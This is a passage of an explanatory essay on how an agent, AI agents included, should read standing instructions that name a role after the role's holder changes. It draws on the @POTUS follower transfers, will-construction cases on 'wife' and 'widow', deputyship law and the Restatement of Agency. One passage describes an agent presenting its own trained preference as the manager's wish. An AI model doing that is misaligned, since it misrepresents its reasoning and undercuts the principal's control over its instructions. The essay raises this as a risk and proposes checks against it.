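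The government had a rule for the accounts themselves. Eggleston (2016), then counsel to the president, distinguished institutional accounts from individual ones in *Disposition of Official Social Media Accounts*. An account for an agency or position, such as @WhiteHouse or @POTUS, would stay with the office for the next administration, while an account for a particular employee would go to the National Archives. This rule determines who may post from an account, but not what its followers wanted.

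When Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2017, Twitter carried the followers of @POTUS over to his administration's account. Gizmodo's *Twitter Apologizes for Making People Follow Donald Trump Against Their Will* reprints the full statement in which Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, explained the decision. He wrote that the Obama administration thought it fair to hand over its followers, though not its old posts, because @POTUS was an institutional account. Anyone who had followed @POTUS before noon that day would then follow both @POTUS44, for Obama's administration, and @POTUS, for Trump's.

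This is the reading that covers both the original and the current occupant, but in practice it was close to role-tracking, because Obama's administration had ended and would have little new to post. A follower who wanted to keep hearing from Obama himself had to follow his personal account, @BarackObama.

During the transfer, Twitter also mistakenly made two groups follow @POTUS: people who had followed @POTUS44 after noon, and some people who had unfollowed @POTUS in the past. Dorsey apologised and estimated that the mistakes affected about 560,000 people. Fortune (2017) reported that Twitter was still working on a fix early the next day, and Dorsey announced later that day that the company had corrected the errors.

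Twitter misread the instruction of people who followed @POTUS44 after noon. The two accounts were already separate when they clicked, and they had chosen the one for Obama's administration, but Twitter treated them as though they had also asked for his successor's. It also treated people who had unfollowed @POTUS as though their instruction to follow it were still in force. In their case, Twitter seems to have relied on an outdated record of the instruction itself rather than of who held the office.

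Some users objected to the plan as well as to the mistakes. The Times of Israel quotes one who wrote, "The 13 million on there followed Obama, not Trump." Another was happy for the old account to become @POTUS44 but objected to being made to follow Trump. The newspaper describes the 560,000 as people left following Trump while most of Obama's followers moved with him. But by Dorsey's account, everyone who had followed @POTUS before noon was supposed to follow both accounts, so fixing the errors did not help earlier followers who had wanted to follow only Obama.

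Four years later, Twitter let users decide whether to follow the new president's account. Axios reported in *Biden won't inherit official White House account Twitter followers* (2020) that Twitter planned to archive Trump's account as @POTUS45, give Joe Biden's administration @POTUS with no followers, and notify the old followers that they could follow the new account. The incoming administration therefore lost millions of followers, and Biden's digital director publicly criticised the change. Twitter gave no reason for it, but Axios cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the glitches and complaints of 2017 may have contributed.

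Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, continued to carry followers over. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, some users complained that it had forced them to follow him. Swann (2025), in *No, Meta isn’t forcing users to follow Trump*, rated the claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. People who followed the account under Biden still followed it under Trump unless they unfollowed or blocked it. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, wrote that White House accounts "change when the occupant of the White House changes." Two days after the inauguration, the archived Biden account and the current one each had 11 million followers on Facebook.

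The fact-check is right that Meta didn't add the account to people's lists. But someone who had followed it to hear from Biden was now getting Trump's posts without asking for them. "Forced" is an exaggeration, since users could unfollow, but the complaint makes sense if they meant to follow the person rather than the office. Meta applied one reading to millions of people who had probably followed the account for different reasons, so it was bound to be wrong for some of them.

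Other users said they had unfollowed the accounts and then found themselves following them again, according to KSL's *US Meta users report automatic refollows of president, VP accounts*. Stone said follow and unfollow requests could take time to go through during a handover. If that explains the reports, Meta's record of what those users wanted was briefly out of date, whether they had meant to follow the office or the person.

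### Which errors people notice

Users complained about the president's accounts on the day of the handover in both 2017 and 2025. Nobody at Equifax had a similar reason to complain about the missing warning, and Equifax discovered the breach 143 days after the government publicised the flaw.

| Case | Kind of failure | What drew attention to it |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 | Stale record | Signs of an intrusion |
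| VA alerts in Alabama, 2019 | Instruction nobody owned | A routine outside visit, then a complaint to inspectors |
| Brevo, 2023 | Instruction nobody owned | Expiry of the domain |
| Twitter, people who chose @POTUS44, 2017 | Wrong reading | Users' complaints |
| Twitter, people who had unfollowed @POTUS, 2017 | Stale record of the instruction | Users' complaints |
| Meta, followers carried over, 2025 | Wrong reading for some followers | Users' complaints |

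Part of the difference is who sees a change. If an agent keeps sending reports to Ana when Ben should have them, Ana sees no change and Ben may not know the reports exist. If the agent switches to Ben when the manager wanted Ana to keep getting them, Ben receives something unfamiliar and Ana may notice her reports have stopped, so either of them could raise the matter.

A missing warning is especially hard to notice because warnings arrive irregularly. Ben might ask about a weekly report after two Fridays without one, but he has no reason to expect a security warning on any particular day. At Equifax, the scan that failed to find the flaw would have added to the impression that nothing was wrong.

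Even so, wrong deliveries are probably harder to notice in most cases than they were with the presidential accounts. Each follower had given the instruction and could see the result, whereas a manager who has reports forwarded to the team lead may never see where they go. Millions of people also followed those accounts during a closely watched political event. If an agent sends Ben a private message meant for Ana, he may assume it was meant for him, or read it and choose not to mention it.

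People also sometimes notice when messages keep going to a role's former occupant. If Ana still works for the company, she can point out that Ben should be getting the reports. If she has left and her mailbox is closed, the sender may receive an automatic notice that delivery failed. But when the sender is software, that notice may go to an inbox nobody reads. It is worse if Ana's mailbox stays open, because it accepts every message and the sender gets no sign of trouble.

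The harms are also hard to compare. The stale list at Equifax contributed to an enormous breach, while the wrong readings at Twitter and Meta mostly annoyed people. But investigators tend to examine failures that have done serious harm, and a misdirected warning that turned out not to matter would probably never appear in a public report. A private message that reached the wrong successor could also do a great deal of damage without becoming public. These cases therefore can't show which direction of error is more common or more harmful on average. They also don't show how often AI agents make such mistakes, since they all involve mailing lists, medical records software, domain registration or social networks. None of them involves someone lying about holding a role.

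Even a full investigation may not establish who received which alerts. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delay in Diagnosis and Subsequent Suicide at a VISN 15 Medical Facility* (2019) examined delays in a patient's care in one of the VA's regional networks. The inspectors couldn't fully determine who had received the view alerts, because a purge had removed the notifications from the relevant period. They recommended that the VA adopt a fail-safe computer system to track test results to the responsible clinicians and monitor what those clinicians did about them. As of November 2020, the VA had still not met that recommendation.

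## How do courts decide whether a description means the office or the person?

A will can leave property to a son's "wife" and take effect decades later, when the son is married to someone else. By then the author is dead and can't explain who they meant. Judges have had to choose between the possible recipients and publish their reasons, which neither Twitter nor Meta had to do when the president's accounts passed to a successor.

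Judges can't ask the author, so they look for what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean. St John's Chambers' *Construction of Wills* (2018), a paper by English barristers, explains this approach through contract cases, including *Arnold v Britton*, a dispute about service charges for chalets. In that case, a majority of the UK Supreme Court warned against using common sense and surrounding circumstances to play down the words. Except in very unusual cases, the language is the most obvious guide to what people meant. But that advice helps little when two people fit the same words at different times, so courts then use a presumption, a starting assumption that holds unless something in the document indicates otherwise.

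### Wives and widows

When a will mentions the wife of a married man, courts presume that it means the woman he was married to when the will was made. The High Court of Australia's *Wood v James* (1954) cites several older cases for this rule, including the English decisions *In re Drew* (1899) and *In re Coley* (1903). Both sides in *Coley* accepted that the rule applies unless the rest of the will suggests another meaning. The presumption follows the person rather than the role, so a later wife gets nothing under it.

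A New Jersey court applied the rule in *Van Syckel v. Van Syckel*. John Van Syckel left a farm of about 92 acres and a woodlot to his son Elijah for life, and then to "the children and wife of my said son Elijah" in equal shares. Elijah's wife at the time was Hannah. She died, Elijah married Sarah, and after Elijah's death Sarah claimed a share of the $5,276.22 from the sale of the land. Vice-Chancellor Green rejected her claim. Only Hannah fit the description when John made his will, so in Green's view the words identified her as completely as her name would have.

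*Meeker v. Draffen* (New York Court of Appeals, 1911) involved almost the same family history, but the second wife won. Hiram Meeker's 1887 will said that if his son Charles died before Hiram's wife, half of certain property would go to "my son's widow and child or children". Charles was married to Isabella, who died in about 1902. He married Nellie in 1906 and died in 1908, while his mother was still alive. The trial court thought that Hiram had meant Isabella, but two appeal courts disagreed, and Nellie took a share.

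The judges explained that "wife" refers to an existing fact. Charles had one wife in 1887, and the word meant her. He had no widow in 1887 and might never leave one, so "widow" could only refer to someone whom later events would identify. The judges also considered why Hiram had included the provision. A woman who lost Charles's support would need something to live on, whoever she was. And since any child of Charles and Nellie would have had a share, it would have been strange to exclude the child's mother.

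In both families, the first wife died, the son remarried, and the second wife outlived him. Much of the difference in outcome comes from one noun, which many people would choose without much thought. The New York judges were wary of treating the noun as a formula. They remarked that "no will has a brother", meaning that a court has to study each author's language separately.

Even an author who plainly foresaw a remarriage may have meant only the current spouse. Green describes an English case, *Franks v. Brooker*, in which a man left money for his daughter, then for her husband during the husband's life, and then for her children "by her present or any future husband". Her husband died and she remarried. The court still excluded the second husband. The will mentioned future husbands only in connection with their children.

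*Estate of Eakins*, a later New York case, involves a longer gap. A mother made her will in 1928 and died in 1929, leaving almost everything in two equal trusts. Each trust would pay its income to one of her sons, then to "his wife", and then to his descendants. Her son Harold was married to Jeannette in 1928, but they divorced in 1948. His second wife died in 1958, and he then married Belle. When Harold died in 1973, Belle claimed the income.

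Belle argued that courts applied the presumption to trusts only to avoid breaking a rule on how long people can tie up property, and that her case raised no such problem. Judge Brewster agreed that it didn't, but he rejected her conclusion because he still had to work out what the mother had intended. The mother's will treated the two sons' families alike. If Belle took Harold's half, his descendants might never receive any of it, since they couldn't expect an inheritance from a woman who wasn't their mother or grandmother. Brewster also found no sign that the mother wanted to benefit someone who joined the family about 34 years after her death.

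He concluded that she had meant Jeannette, so Belle received nothing and the income went to the children of Harold's late daughter. But he did not say whether Jeannette was still alive, or whether she could have claimed as Harold's former wife. His decision therefore rules out role-tracking but is consistent with both occupant-tracking and the lapsing reading, under which Jeannette's right would have ended with the marriage.

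### What can displace the presumption

*Wood v James* is the most useful of these cases on exceptions, because the three judges disagreed about whether one applied. In 1931 Arthur Wood insured his life for £2,000. The money was to go to "the wife of the assured" if it became payable during her lifetime, and otherwise to those of his children who survived him. He was married to Irene, with whom he had three children. After Irene died in 1941, Arthur married Mary. He died in 1953. Mary and the children both claimed the money, and the children won by two to one.

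Chief Justice Dixon and Justice Kitto argued from ordinary experience that a married man who buys such a policy is usually thinking of his current wife, and is much less likely to be thinking of any woman who may one day be his widow. They found further support in the condition about the wife's lifetime, which would have been pointless if "the wife" meant whichever wife survived Arthur, because she would necessarily be alive when he died. The condition made sense only if the wife might die before him, as Irene did.

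Justice McTiernan, who dissented, thought the same condition pointed to the wife who was alive when the money became payable. He also relied on the policy's purpose, because a wife would need support after Arthur's death whether he had married her before or after 1931. The majority accepted that Arthur probably wanted to provide for someone who would need help, but replied that this didn't show whether he meant Irene or any widow he might leave. In their view, a court had to begin with the words describing the beneficiary.

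The judges had several earlier exceptions to compare with Arthur's policy.

- In *In re Drew*, trustees could spend income on a man, "his wife and children". The judge thought this meant any wife, because he couldn't believe that the author wanted to provide for a second wife's children and leave her out.
- *In re Browne's Policy* (1903) concerned life insurance "for the benefit of his wife and children", and the judge used similar reasoning to include a later wife.
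- *In re Parker's Policies* (1906) concerned a policy for a man's "widow and children". The judge held that "widow" meant whoever became his widow.

Dixon and Kitto explained the second of these by suggesting that a man who mentions his wife and children together may be thinking of his family as a group whose membership can change. Arthur's policy was different, because the children received nothing unless his wife died first. But mentioning a wife and children together doesn't always displace the presumption, since John Van Syckel did so and Sarah still lost.

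An author who wants to include later wives can say so. The trusts in the Chancery Division's *In re Coleman* (1936), for example, were for a son "and any wife he might marry". Another exception arises when the man has no wife at the date of the will, because the author can't have had a current wife in mind. In the Pennsylvania case *Brown's Estate*, Judge Gummey distinguished an earlier decision on the ground that the son in it had been unmarried when his mother provided for a wife.

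*Brown's Estate* shows how one phrase can divide a court. A mother left income to her son and then "to his wife, Isadora P. Brown", with the capital going to his children "if he shall leave no wife him surviving". Isadora died and he married Margaret. The first judge thought the second phrase covered Margaret and awarded her the income. Gummey and the majority reversed the decision "with some hesitation", because the will did not direct payment to any wife but Isadora, and one judge dissented. A manager could easily create the same problem by writing "Send the report to Ana, the team lead, or to the finance director if there is no team lead." Once Ben is appointed, there is a team lead, but no explicit instruction to send him the report.

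### Titles and offices

The Court of Appeal's *In re Whorwood*, an English case that ended in 1887, suggests, though not very clearly, that a gift to someone named by title is meant for the person, even though the title passes from one holder to the next. A clergyman had left a silver-gilt cup "To Lord Sherborne and his heirs" as an heirloom. The law report lists the issues as a gift to a person holding a title, lapse and heirlooms. Lapse here means that a gift fails because its recipient dies before the person who made the will, which is different from the lapsing reading of an instruction. If the clergyman had meant any holder of the title, one lord's death wouldn't have mattered as long as he had a successor.

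According to the Christie's catalogue entry for the cup, a court awarded it to the clergyman's butler, who was entitled to whatever the will hadn't given to others. One would expect this result if "Lord Sherborne" meant a particular man and the gift lapsed. But the entry also mentions a later codicil (an amendment to the will) that replaced the gift, so the award alone doesn't show how the court understood the title.

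In *Re Ray's Will Trusts, Public Trustee v Barry* (1936), a nun left her property to whoever was abbess of her convent when she died. Her wording made clear that she meant the office, which was left open in the other cases. But one of the nuns who witnessed the will later became the abbess, and section 15 of the Wills Act 1837 cancels gifts to witnesses. The court upheld the gift, holding that the abbess took the property as trustee for the convent, not for her own benefit, and that nobody could have known when she signed as a witness that she would receive it.

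The first of those reasons is also useful outside convents. A lord who receives a cup can enjoy it as his own, while an abbess who receives property for her convent has to use it for the convent and leave it behind when she goes. Ana is like the abbess when she receives the weekly report, because she reads it on the team's behalf, and like the lord when she receives the birthday card. Whether the recipient gets something personally or handles it for someone else is therefore a better test than whether the instruction contains a name or a title.

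### Rules that favour the office

When legislators give work to officials, they make the opposite assumption to the one about wives. Under section 12 of the UK's *Interpretation Act 1978*, a power or duty that an Act gives to the holder of an office "as such" belongs to "the holder for the time being of the office". The section also lets people use statutory powers, and requires them to perform statutory duties, "from time to time as occasion requires". Both rules give way if the Act that gives the power or duty shows a contrary intention. Ireland's *Interpretation Act 2005* contains a similar rule for powers.

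The two halves of section 12 describe a standing instruction that follows the role. The first makes the power or duty repeatable, and the second gives it to whoever holds the office on each occasion. The gifts to widows and abbesses were different because each depended on a single future event, which fixed one person as the recipient.

| Words | When someone has to fit them | Who that is |
|---|---|---|
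| "wife of my said son" (*Van Syckel*) | When the author makes the will | Hannah |
| "my son's widow" (*Meeker*) | When the son dies | Nellie |
| Whoever is abbess (*Re Ray's Will Trusts*) | When the author dies | The abbess on that date |
| Holder of an office (section 12) | Each time the power or duty applies | The current holder |

*Meeker* is therefore evidence that a description can refer to whoever fits it at a later time, but not that the person it refers to should keep changing after that. The instruction "Give the files to whoever leads the team when the project closes" resembles the gift to the abbess. If Ben receives the files and Carla later succeeds him, the agent has no instruction to send them again.

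Court cases against officials raise the same question when the official leaves office before the case ends. Under Rule 25(d) of the US *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, if a public officer who is a party "in an official capacity" dies, resigns or otherwise leaves office, the case continues and the successor automatically becomes the party. Later documents should use the successor's name, but the court must overlook a wrong name unless it affects a party's substantial rights. The court can issue an order confirming the change, but the change takes effect without one.

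Rule 25(d) settles who is meant when a lawsuit names an official who has left office. It also makes the out-of-date paperwork mostly harmless, but only because a judge is there to disregard the error and let the suit proceed against the right official. An agent sending an email can't rely on that, because a message with Ana's address on it goes to Ana even if it was meant for her successor.

The rule applies only to officers sued in their official capacity, and the same officer can also be sued as an individual. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin explained the difference when a lawyer asked it to replace Litscher, a defendant, with Frank, who had succeeded him as Secretary. Someone who wants a court order against a policy normally sues the official in an official capacity, because the policy will remain under the next Secretary. Someone who wants money damages has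 to sue the official as an individual. The name and job title may be identical in both cases, so the court has to look at what the claimant wants.

A successor who is substituted into a case doesn't necessarily adopt everything the predecessor decided. When an official leaves office, the *General Provisions* of the Texas rules for appeals require the court to pause certain cases that it is hearing for the first time, so that the successor can reconsider the disputed decision. In other cases, the successor takes over without a pause, and the court's judgment binds them as it would the original party. Minnesota's rule, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, is more restrictive and allows a case to continue with a successor if someone satisfies the court that there is a substantial need to continue.

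The pause in Texas suggests a sensible way to handle approvals. Suppose Ana has refused a purchase and the agent is about to cancel the order when Ben takes over. If the instruction follows the role, the agent should ask Ben from now on, but that doesn't settle whether Ana's refusal binds him. The 30-day review in OpenClaw's social media example left a similar gap.

Lawyers use the Latin term persona designata for a person chosen as an individual rather than as the holder of an office or a member of a class. If a statute gives a power to a judge, for example, the question under this doctrine is whether the power belongs to the court or to the judge personally. The same question can arise under section 12, because the words "as such" limit the section to powers and duties that go with the office. The section therefore sets out what follows once a court has decided that a power is official,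 but not how the court should decide.

The Court of Appeal in England applied the idea to insurance in *Cousins v Sun Life Assurance Society* (1933), which the High Court of Australia discusses at length. The policies were for "Lilian Cousins, the wife of the life assured". One judge described her as a persona designata because the policies identified her by name. She had an immediate right to the benefit, which would pass to her estate if she died before her husband, even though her death would end the marriage. The court thus treated "the wife" as only a description of Lilian.

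### A deputy chosen by job title

In 2018 the Court of Protection in England had to decide whether to give control of a woman's money to whoever held a particular job instead of to a named person. The court appoints deputies to manage the affairs of people who lack the mental capacity to do so themselves. Section 19 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets it appoint "the holder for the time being of a specified office or position". Local authorities had traditionally used this provision, but this application came from a company called Focus, which had taken over the work from a council.

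Wrigleys' *Can deputyship appointments be inherited by successive office holders of approved organisations?* describes the case, *Re SH*, in detail. SH was 71, had a persistent delusional disorder, and owned less than £10,000. Focus asked the court to appoint its Head of Business Development and Client Finance as deputy. Sarah Hawker, who held that post, signed the application. She changed her name to Savage during the case but kept the same job title.

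Judge Hilder was sceptical at first. She saw no advantage in appointing whoever held a post rather than a named individual, and worried that it wouldn't be clear who was acting as deputy. The Public Guardian, the official who supervises deputies, was content with Savage but objected to appointing whoever held her post, because if she left, the court would have no chance to decide whether her successor was suitable. Focus replied that any successor would probably have similar experience, and that a fresh application each time the post changed hands would cost SH money and bring her no real benefit.

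The judge allowed the appointment to continue with each new holder of the post. Section 12 of the Interpretation Act helped her reach this conclusion, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2018) notes. But she required notice to the Public Guardian when the deputy left the post, so that the Public Guardian could review the successor and return to court if there was a problem. She also came to see the arrangement as transparent, because an organisation should always be clear about who holds a given office. That requirement is reasonable, but organisations don't always meet it, as the out-of-date mailing list at Equifax shows.

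A successor therefore gains control of SH's money before the check happens. This seems tolerable when the sums are small. The court also required £10,000 of security, because it wasn't satisfied with the company's insurance. Wrigleys suggests the court might decide differently for someone with more money at stake.

The order has a weakness that anyone who writes instructions could repeat. As quoted by Wrigleys, it places the duty to give notice of a handover on the person who held the post "at the date of the appointment". Read literally, that means only Savage. Although the appointment follows the office, the quoted words wouldn't require her successor to report the next handover. 39 Essex Chambers describes the duty more broadly, as applying to the person holding the office, which is presumably what the judge intended.

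Section 19 also forbids the court from appointing a deputy without their consent, which is awkward when the future holder of a post is unknown. Taking a job that includes the work could reasonably count as consent, provided the new person knows it is included. Ben should likewise know that approving an agent's spending is now part of his job, or he may think its first request is a mistake.

The Act also allows successors to be named in advance. In *Re H*, Lush (2015) approved a series of deputies from the circle of people who supported H. He recognised that the circle could change, but gave most weight to the peace of mind it would bring F and M, who wanted to put their affairs in order, to have the deputies arranged. He compared the future deputies' role to that of godparents and hoped they would feel a strong personal commitment to H. When an instruction depends on trust, such as a manager's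 instruction to share private travel plans, "Ana, and Carla after her" may work better than a name or a job title alone.

### How far the cases apply to instructions

The presumption about wives would be a poor default for an agent. "Team lead" resembles "wife" more than "widow", since someone already holds the job when the manager writes, so an agent that borrowed the rule would keep sending Ana the reports. But Dixon and Kitto based the rule on what a married man is likely to have in mind when he provides for his wife, and managers don't usually think of the recipient of a weekly report that way. Section 12 is a better starting point for work that comes with a job, though it would be wrong for the birthday card, which is for Ana personally.

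The judges' way of testing a presumption is more useful than the presumption itself. Brewster checked how each reading would affect the rest of the mother's plan, and the majority in *Wood v James* asked whether a reading would make some of the words pointless. An agent can apply both tests. If a manager writes "Send the figures to the team lead, who can correct them before Friday's meeting", sending them to Ana after she has left would defeat the second half of the sentence. The redundancy test deserves less weight here than in court. Lawyers often draft wills and insurance policies, so a court can expect each phrase to serve a purpose, but people who type instructions to an agent often repeat themselves.

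The cases are also weak evidence of how often people mean the office or the person, because judges appeal to common experience without measuring it, and a clear will seldom needs a judge to interpret it. In most of these disputes, somebody who stood to gain came forward to argue for a reading, but Ben won't do that for a report he has never heard of.

The main difference between a court and an agent is that the agent can usually ask. Arthur Wood's family needed four judges to interpret a phrase that he could have explained in a sentence. A manager who is still at the company can say whether Ben should get the reports, and can change the instruction. A court has to work out what a dead author meant when writing, even if that person would have wanted something else by the time they died, whereas an agent should care more about what the manager wants now.

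If the manager has left as well, some of the instructions are closer to a will. The manager asked for the reports and the spending checks on the company's behalf, so whoever now holds the manager's job can decide where they should go. But the birthday card may have been a personal gesture, and the new manager knows no better than the agent whether the old one would have wanted it to continue.

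## How can an agent infer the intended reading from the purpose of the instruction?

Even the plainest order leaves most of its meaning unsaid. Francis Lieber, a legal scholar, illustrated this in the 1830s with a housekeeper who gives a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat." In the passage, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, Lieber lists eight things the servant has to infer, such as that the money is for the butcher, the meat is for the family, and neither is for him. Lieber thought spelling these out would be useless, because each explanation would need explanations of its own.

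One of the eight is that the servant should go to the butcher who usually supplies the family, or to some other convenient stall. Suppose that butcher has retired and sold his shop. The servant will go to the new owner, because the family went to the old one for good meat at a fair price, not for his company. He can work this out from a rough idea of why the family used that butcher, without a theory of descriptions.

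Eskridge (1995), in *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, observes that the order to fetch soupmeat seems simple because the housekeeper and servant share assumptions that turn out to be true. When Ben replaces Ana, an assumption the manager and agent shared in January stops being true. The agent then has to work out what the manager wanted from "the team lead".

### Why the manager chose this recipient

The main test is to ask why the manager chose this recipient, and then to find out who fits that reason now. The manager may have chosen Ana because the team lead is responsible for the work, controls a budget or needs to know what the reports contain. After the handover, those reasons apply to Ben. But the manager may instead have chosen her because of trust in her, her knowledge of a subject, their friendship, or consent she has already given. Ben doesn't acquire any of these just by becoming team lead.

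Often the manager has more than one reason, and the way they combine determines which of the four readings applies.

| Why the manager chose Ana | Reading | Recipient after the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Her job | Role-tracking | Ben |
| Something about her personally | Occupant-tracking | Ana |
| Both, and neither is enough alone | Lapsing | Nobody, until the manager decides |
| Both, and either is enough alone | Both people | Ana and Ben |

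The manager's travel plans belong in the third row, because neither Ana's job nor the manager's trust in her was enough alone.

An agent can start to infer the reason for an instruction from what it has to do for the recipient. Notifications usually go to someone who has to act on them, which suggests that the instruction follows the role. But a manager might write "Tell the team lead when the Harris contract is signed" because Ana, the current team lead, spent a year on the contract and will want to know how it ended.

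Approval also tends to go with the job, but it can stay with the person when it depends on their expertise. If the agent is told to have the team lead check every Portuguese translation, and Ana is the only person in the office who speaks Portuguese, Ben's approval doesn't serve the purpose. Consent stays with the person who gave it. Suppose the instruction is to put the team lead's mobile number on the customer website, and Ana agreed to this in January. The instruction may well follow the role, but her agreement doesn't, so the agent has to ask Ben before it publishes his number.

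If the manager wants the team lead to see the salary file because the lead sets salaries, then when Ben replaces Ana as lead, he should gain access and she should lose it. An agent can easily forget to remove Ana's access. If it acts only when somebody new arrives, it will let Ben in and leave her access in place, accidentally following the "both people" reading.

An agent can work out who should receive a payment from what the money is for. A monthly allowance for being on call goes to whoever is on call that month. A bonus for a project that Ana finished in May is hers, even if the agent pays it in August, when Ben is the lead. Thanks are also for past work, so "Thank the team lead when a project ends" normally refers to the person who led the project. If Ben took over from Ana in the final week, an agent that thanks only Ben will offend her and embarrass him.

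These are starting points, like the courts' presumption about wives in wills, and evidence about the particular instruction should override them. If the instruction also sends the report to the finance director and the head of legal, the manager probably chose recipients by job. Ana's replies to earlier reports are also evidence. If she used each report to assign the next week's work, she needed it as team lead. If she and the manager mostly exchanged jokes about it, she may have been getting it as a friend.

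### What a reasonable agent would understand

American lawyers have a standard for this kind of inference in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law on people who act for others. It isn't a statute, but courts rely on it. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which a federal court consulted it to decide whether terms printed on packages of roof shingles applied to homeowners whose roofers had opened the packages.

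Under Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints, an agent has authority to do what the principal (the person the agent acts for) has asked for or implied, plus whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The agent must interpret both the instructions and the objectives reasonably. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, it should use that meaning. Otherwise it should read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, in light of the context and any circumstances it has notice of.

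The section fits a standing instruction well because it refers to two different times. The agent infers the principal's objectives from "the circumstances creating the agency", which for the reports are those of January, when the manager wrote the instruction. But the agent's understanding has to be reasonable "when the agent determines how to act", which is in July. The agent therefore has to work out what the manager's January objective requires in July. If it knows about Ben's appointment, it can't defend a delivery to Ana by pointing out that she was the team lead in January.

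Open Casebook gives examples of where such authority stops. An agent hired to buy first-edition gaming books can sign a purchase agreement for them, but can't accept a clause that sends the principal's unrelated legal claims to arbitration. Similarly, an agent that concludes the reports should go to Ben can send them to him, but it can't also give him access to the manager's private folder, even if the background would help him read them.

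Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which deals with changed circumstances, an agent's authority ends when the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent" to the action. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016) gives the example of an agent told to buy silver who finds that the price has doubled overnight. The agent should infer that the order has ended, or is at least suspended.

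A handover can be a change of this kind. If the agent should see that the manager wouldn't want Ana to have the reports any more, it has no authority to keep sending them to her. But section 3.09 only ends authority, and the agent needs authority under section 2.02 to send the reports to Ben. It may have good grounds to stop writing to Ana but not to start writing to Ben. On the day of the handover, an agent that sends private travel plans probably has good grounds only to stop.

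The Restatement concerns people and organisations that have agreed to act for someone, so it doesn't settle the legal position of an AI agent. But the Restatement's reasoning about instructions is easy to apply to AI agents, because neither test depends on the agent being human.

### What the manager would have said

An agent can also find the purpose by imagining what the manager would have said in January if told that Ana would leave in July. The manager would probably have wanted the weekly reports sent to whoever took over from Ana, but might have wanted the birthday card sent to her new office.

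Greenawalt's *From the Bottom Up* (1997), a legal scholar's study of informal instructions, applies this test to a basketball coach's instruction. Her team is three points ahead with twenty-four seconds left, and she tells the players not to shoot. Then Cheryl gets the ball under the basket, unguarded, with a shot she almost never misses. If a player had asked beforehand about very easy shots, the coach might have forbidden them too, said that of course they were fine, or replied that she hadn't thought of them and decided on the spot.

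That last answer is probably the most common one for handovers. A manager who types "the team lead" in January often has no view about Ana's successor, so the agent has to predict a decision that the manager never made. The prediction also depends on how the agent describes the future. The manager might have let Ana keep the reports if told that she would move to another floor, but would certainly have said no if told that she would join a competitor.

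The main weakness of the test is that the agent can present its own preference as the manager's answer. Suppose one agent's training favours finishing tasks and another's favours protecting private information. If both are asked what the manager would have said about the travel plans, the first may well answer that they should go to Ben, and the second that nobody should get them. Each presents its answer as the manager's wish without having consulted the manager. This is harder to catch than openly ignoring instructions, because the agent's explanation will sound respectful of them.

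A partial safeguard is to require the agent to cite something the manager said or did that would probably have been different if the manager had intended the other reading. "The manager asked Ana to correct the figures before each Friday meeting" counts, because only a working team lead would do that job. "Managers generally want their teams to be informed" doesn't count, because it would be just as true if this manager had wanted Ana personally. A company that runs many agents can also record their predictions and compare them with managers' answers when someone does ask.

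### Complaints about Ben

Sometimes neither the role nor the person gives an acceptable answer. Suppose customers have been complaining about Ben, an ordinary member of the team. In January the manager tells the agent, "Send any complaints about Ben to the team lead." In July Ben becomes the team lead, and then another complaint about him arrives.

A role-tracking agent sends the complaint to Ben, who can ignore it or find out who complained. An occupant-tracking agent sends it to Ana, who no longer has authority over Ben and may have left the company. Sending it to both has both problems. If the instruction is read as having lapsed, nobody receives the complaint, which benefits Ben.

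The purpose test at least explains why the instruction no longer works. The manager chose the team lead because that person could supervise Ben and wasn't Ben. The team lead met both conditions until the handover in July, when Ben took over the role. Whoever supervises Ben in his new job, possibly the manager, probably fits the purpose now.

Imagining the conversation with the manager helps more with ruling Ben out than with choosing someone else. The manager is very unlikely to have said "Then let Ben handle them," but might have wanted the complaints personally or had them sent to the personnel department. The agent should keep the complaint from Ben, leave it where it can't get lost, and ask the manager who should receive it. Complaints about other members of the team can still go to Ben if the manager has a similar instruction for those.

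### Whether purpose lets an agent rewrite instructions

An agent that can appeal to purpose could justify almost any recipient. Greenawalt quotes Eskridge's longer version of the soup meat story, which shows how this might happen. Georgia goes away for some time and leaves her housekeeper, Kent, with a standing instruction to fetch soup meat every Monday from Store X. Store X burns down, so he goes to Store Y. Georgia writes that she is worried about the children's cholesterol, and when the butcher tells him soup meat is full of it, Kent buys chicken. Then the city introduces rationing, and he decides to do without meat altogether. He could give Georgia a decent reason for every change, but by the end the only part of her instruction he still follows is to go shopping.

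The law of agency also gives the objectors some support. Under section 8.09 of the Restatement, an agent must act only within its authority and comply with all lawful instructions from the principal. That duty to comply would mean little if the agent could first decide what the instructions ought to have been.

One reply is that a phrase such as "the team lead" has no neutral, literal reading. The phrase doesn't include a date, so an agent that keeps using Ana's saved address has chosen a reading just as much as one that looks up Ben's. Purpose helps the agent choose between two people the phrase could mean. Kent's chicken is different, because Georgia wouldn't recognise any reading of "soup meat" that includes chicken. This suggests that an agent may use purpose to choose among the recipients the wording permits, but needs the manager's agreement to go beyond them. On that view, it can't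 send the complaints about Ben to the personnel department on its own initiative, even if that would be sensible.

An agent has less room to depart from the wording when the instruction names Ana. A name can stand in for a role, but sending Ben something addressed to Ana goes against the words, so the agent should have strong evidence that the role was meant. Greenawalt discusses a similar doubt in the shopping example, where Georgia has written "Monday" but often mixes up the days, and Kent thinks there is a 55 percent chance that she meant Tuesday. Greenawalt suggests that Kent may still do better to go on Monday, because Georgia was responsible for writing the right day and will more readily forgive a mistake that follows her words than a wrong guess about what she meant.

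That advice suits an employer and a housekeeper who want to stay on good terms, when a mistake would do little harm. It is less convincing when the mistake harms someone else. A manager may well forgive an agent for sending a security warning to Ana because the instruction named her, but Ben's systems will still be unpatched.

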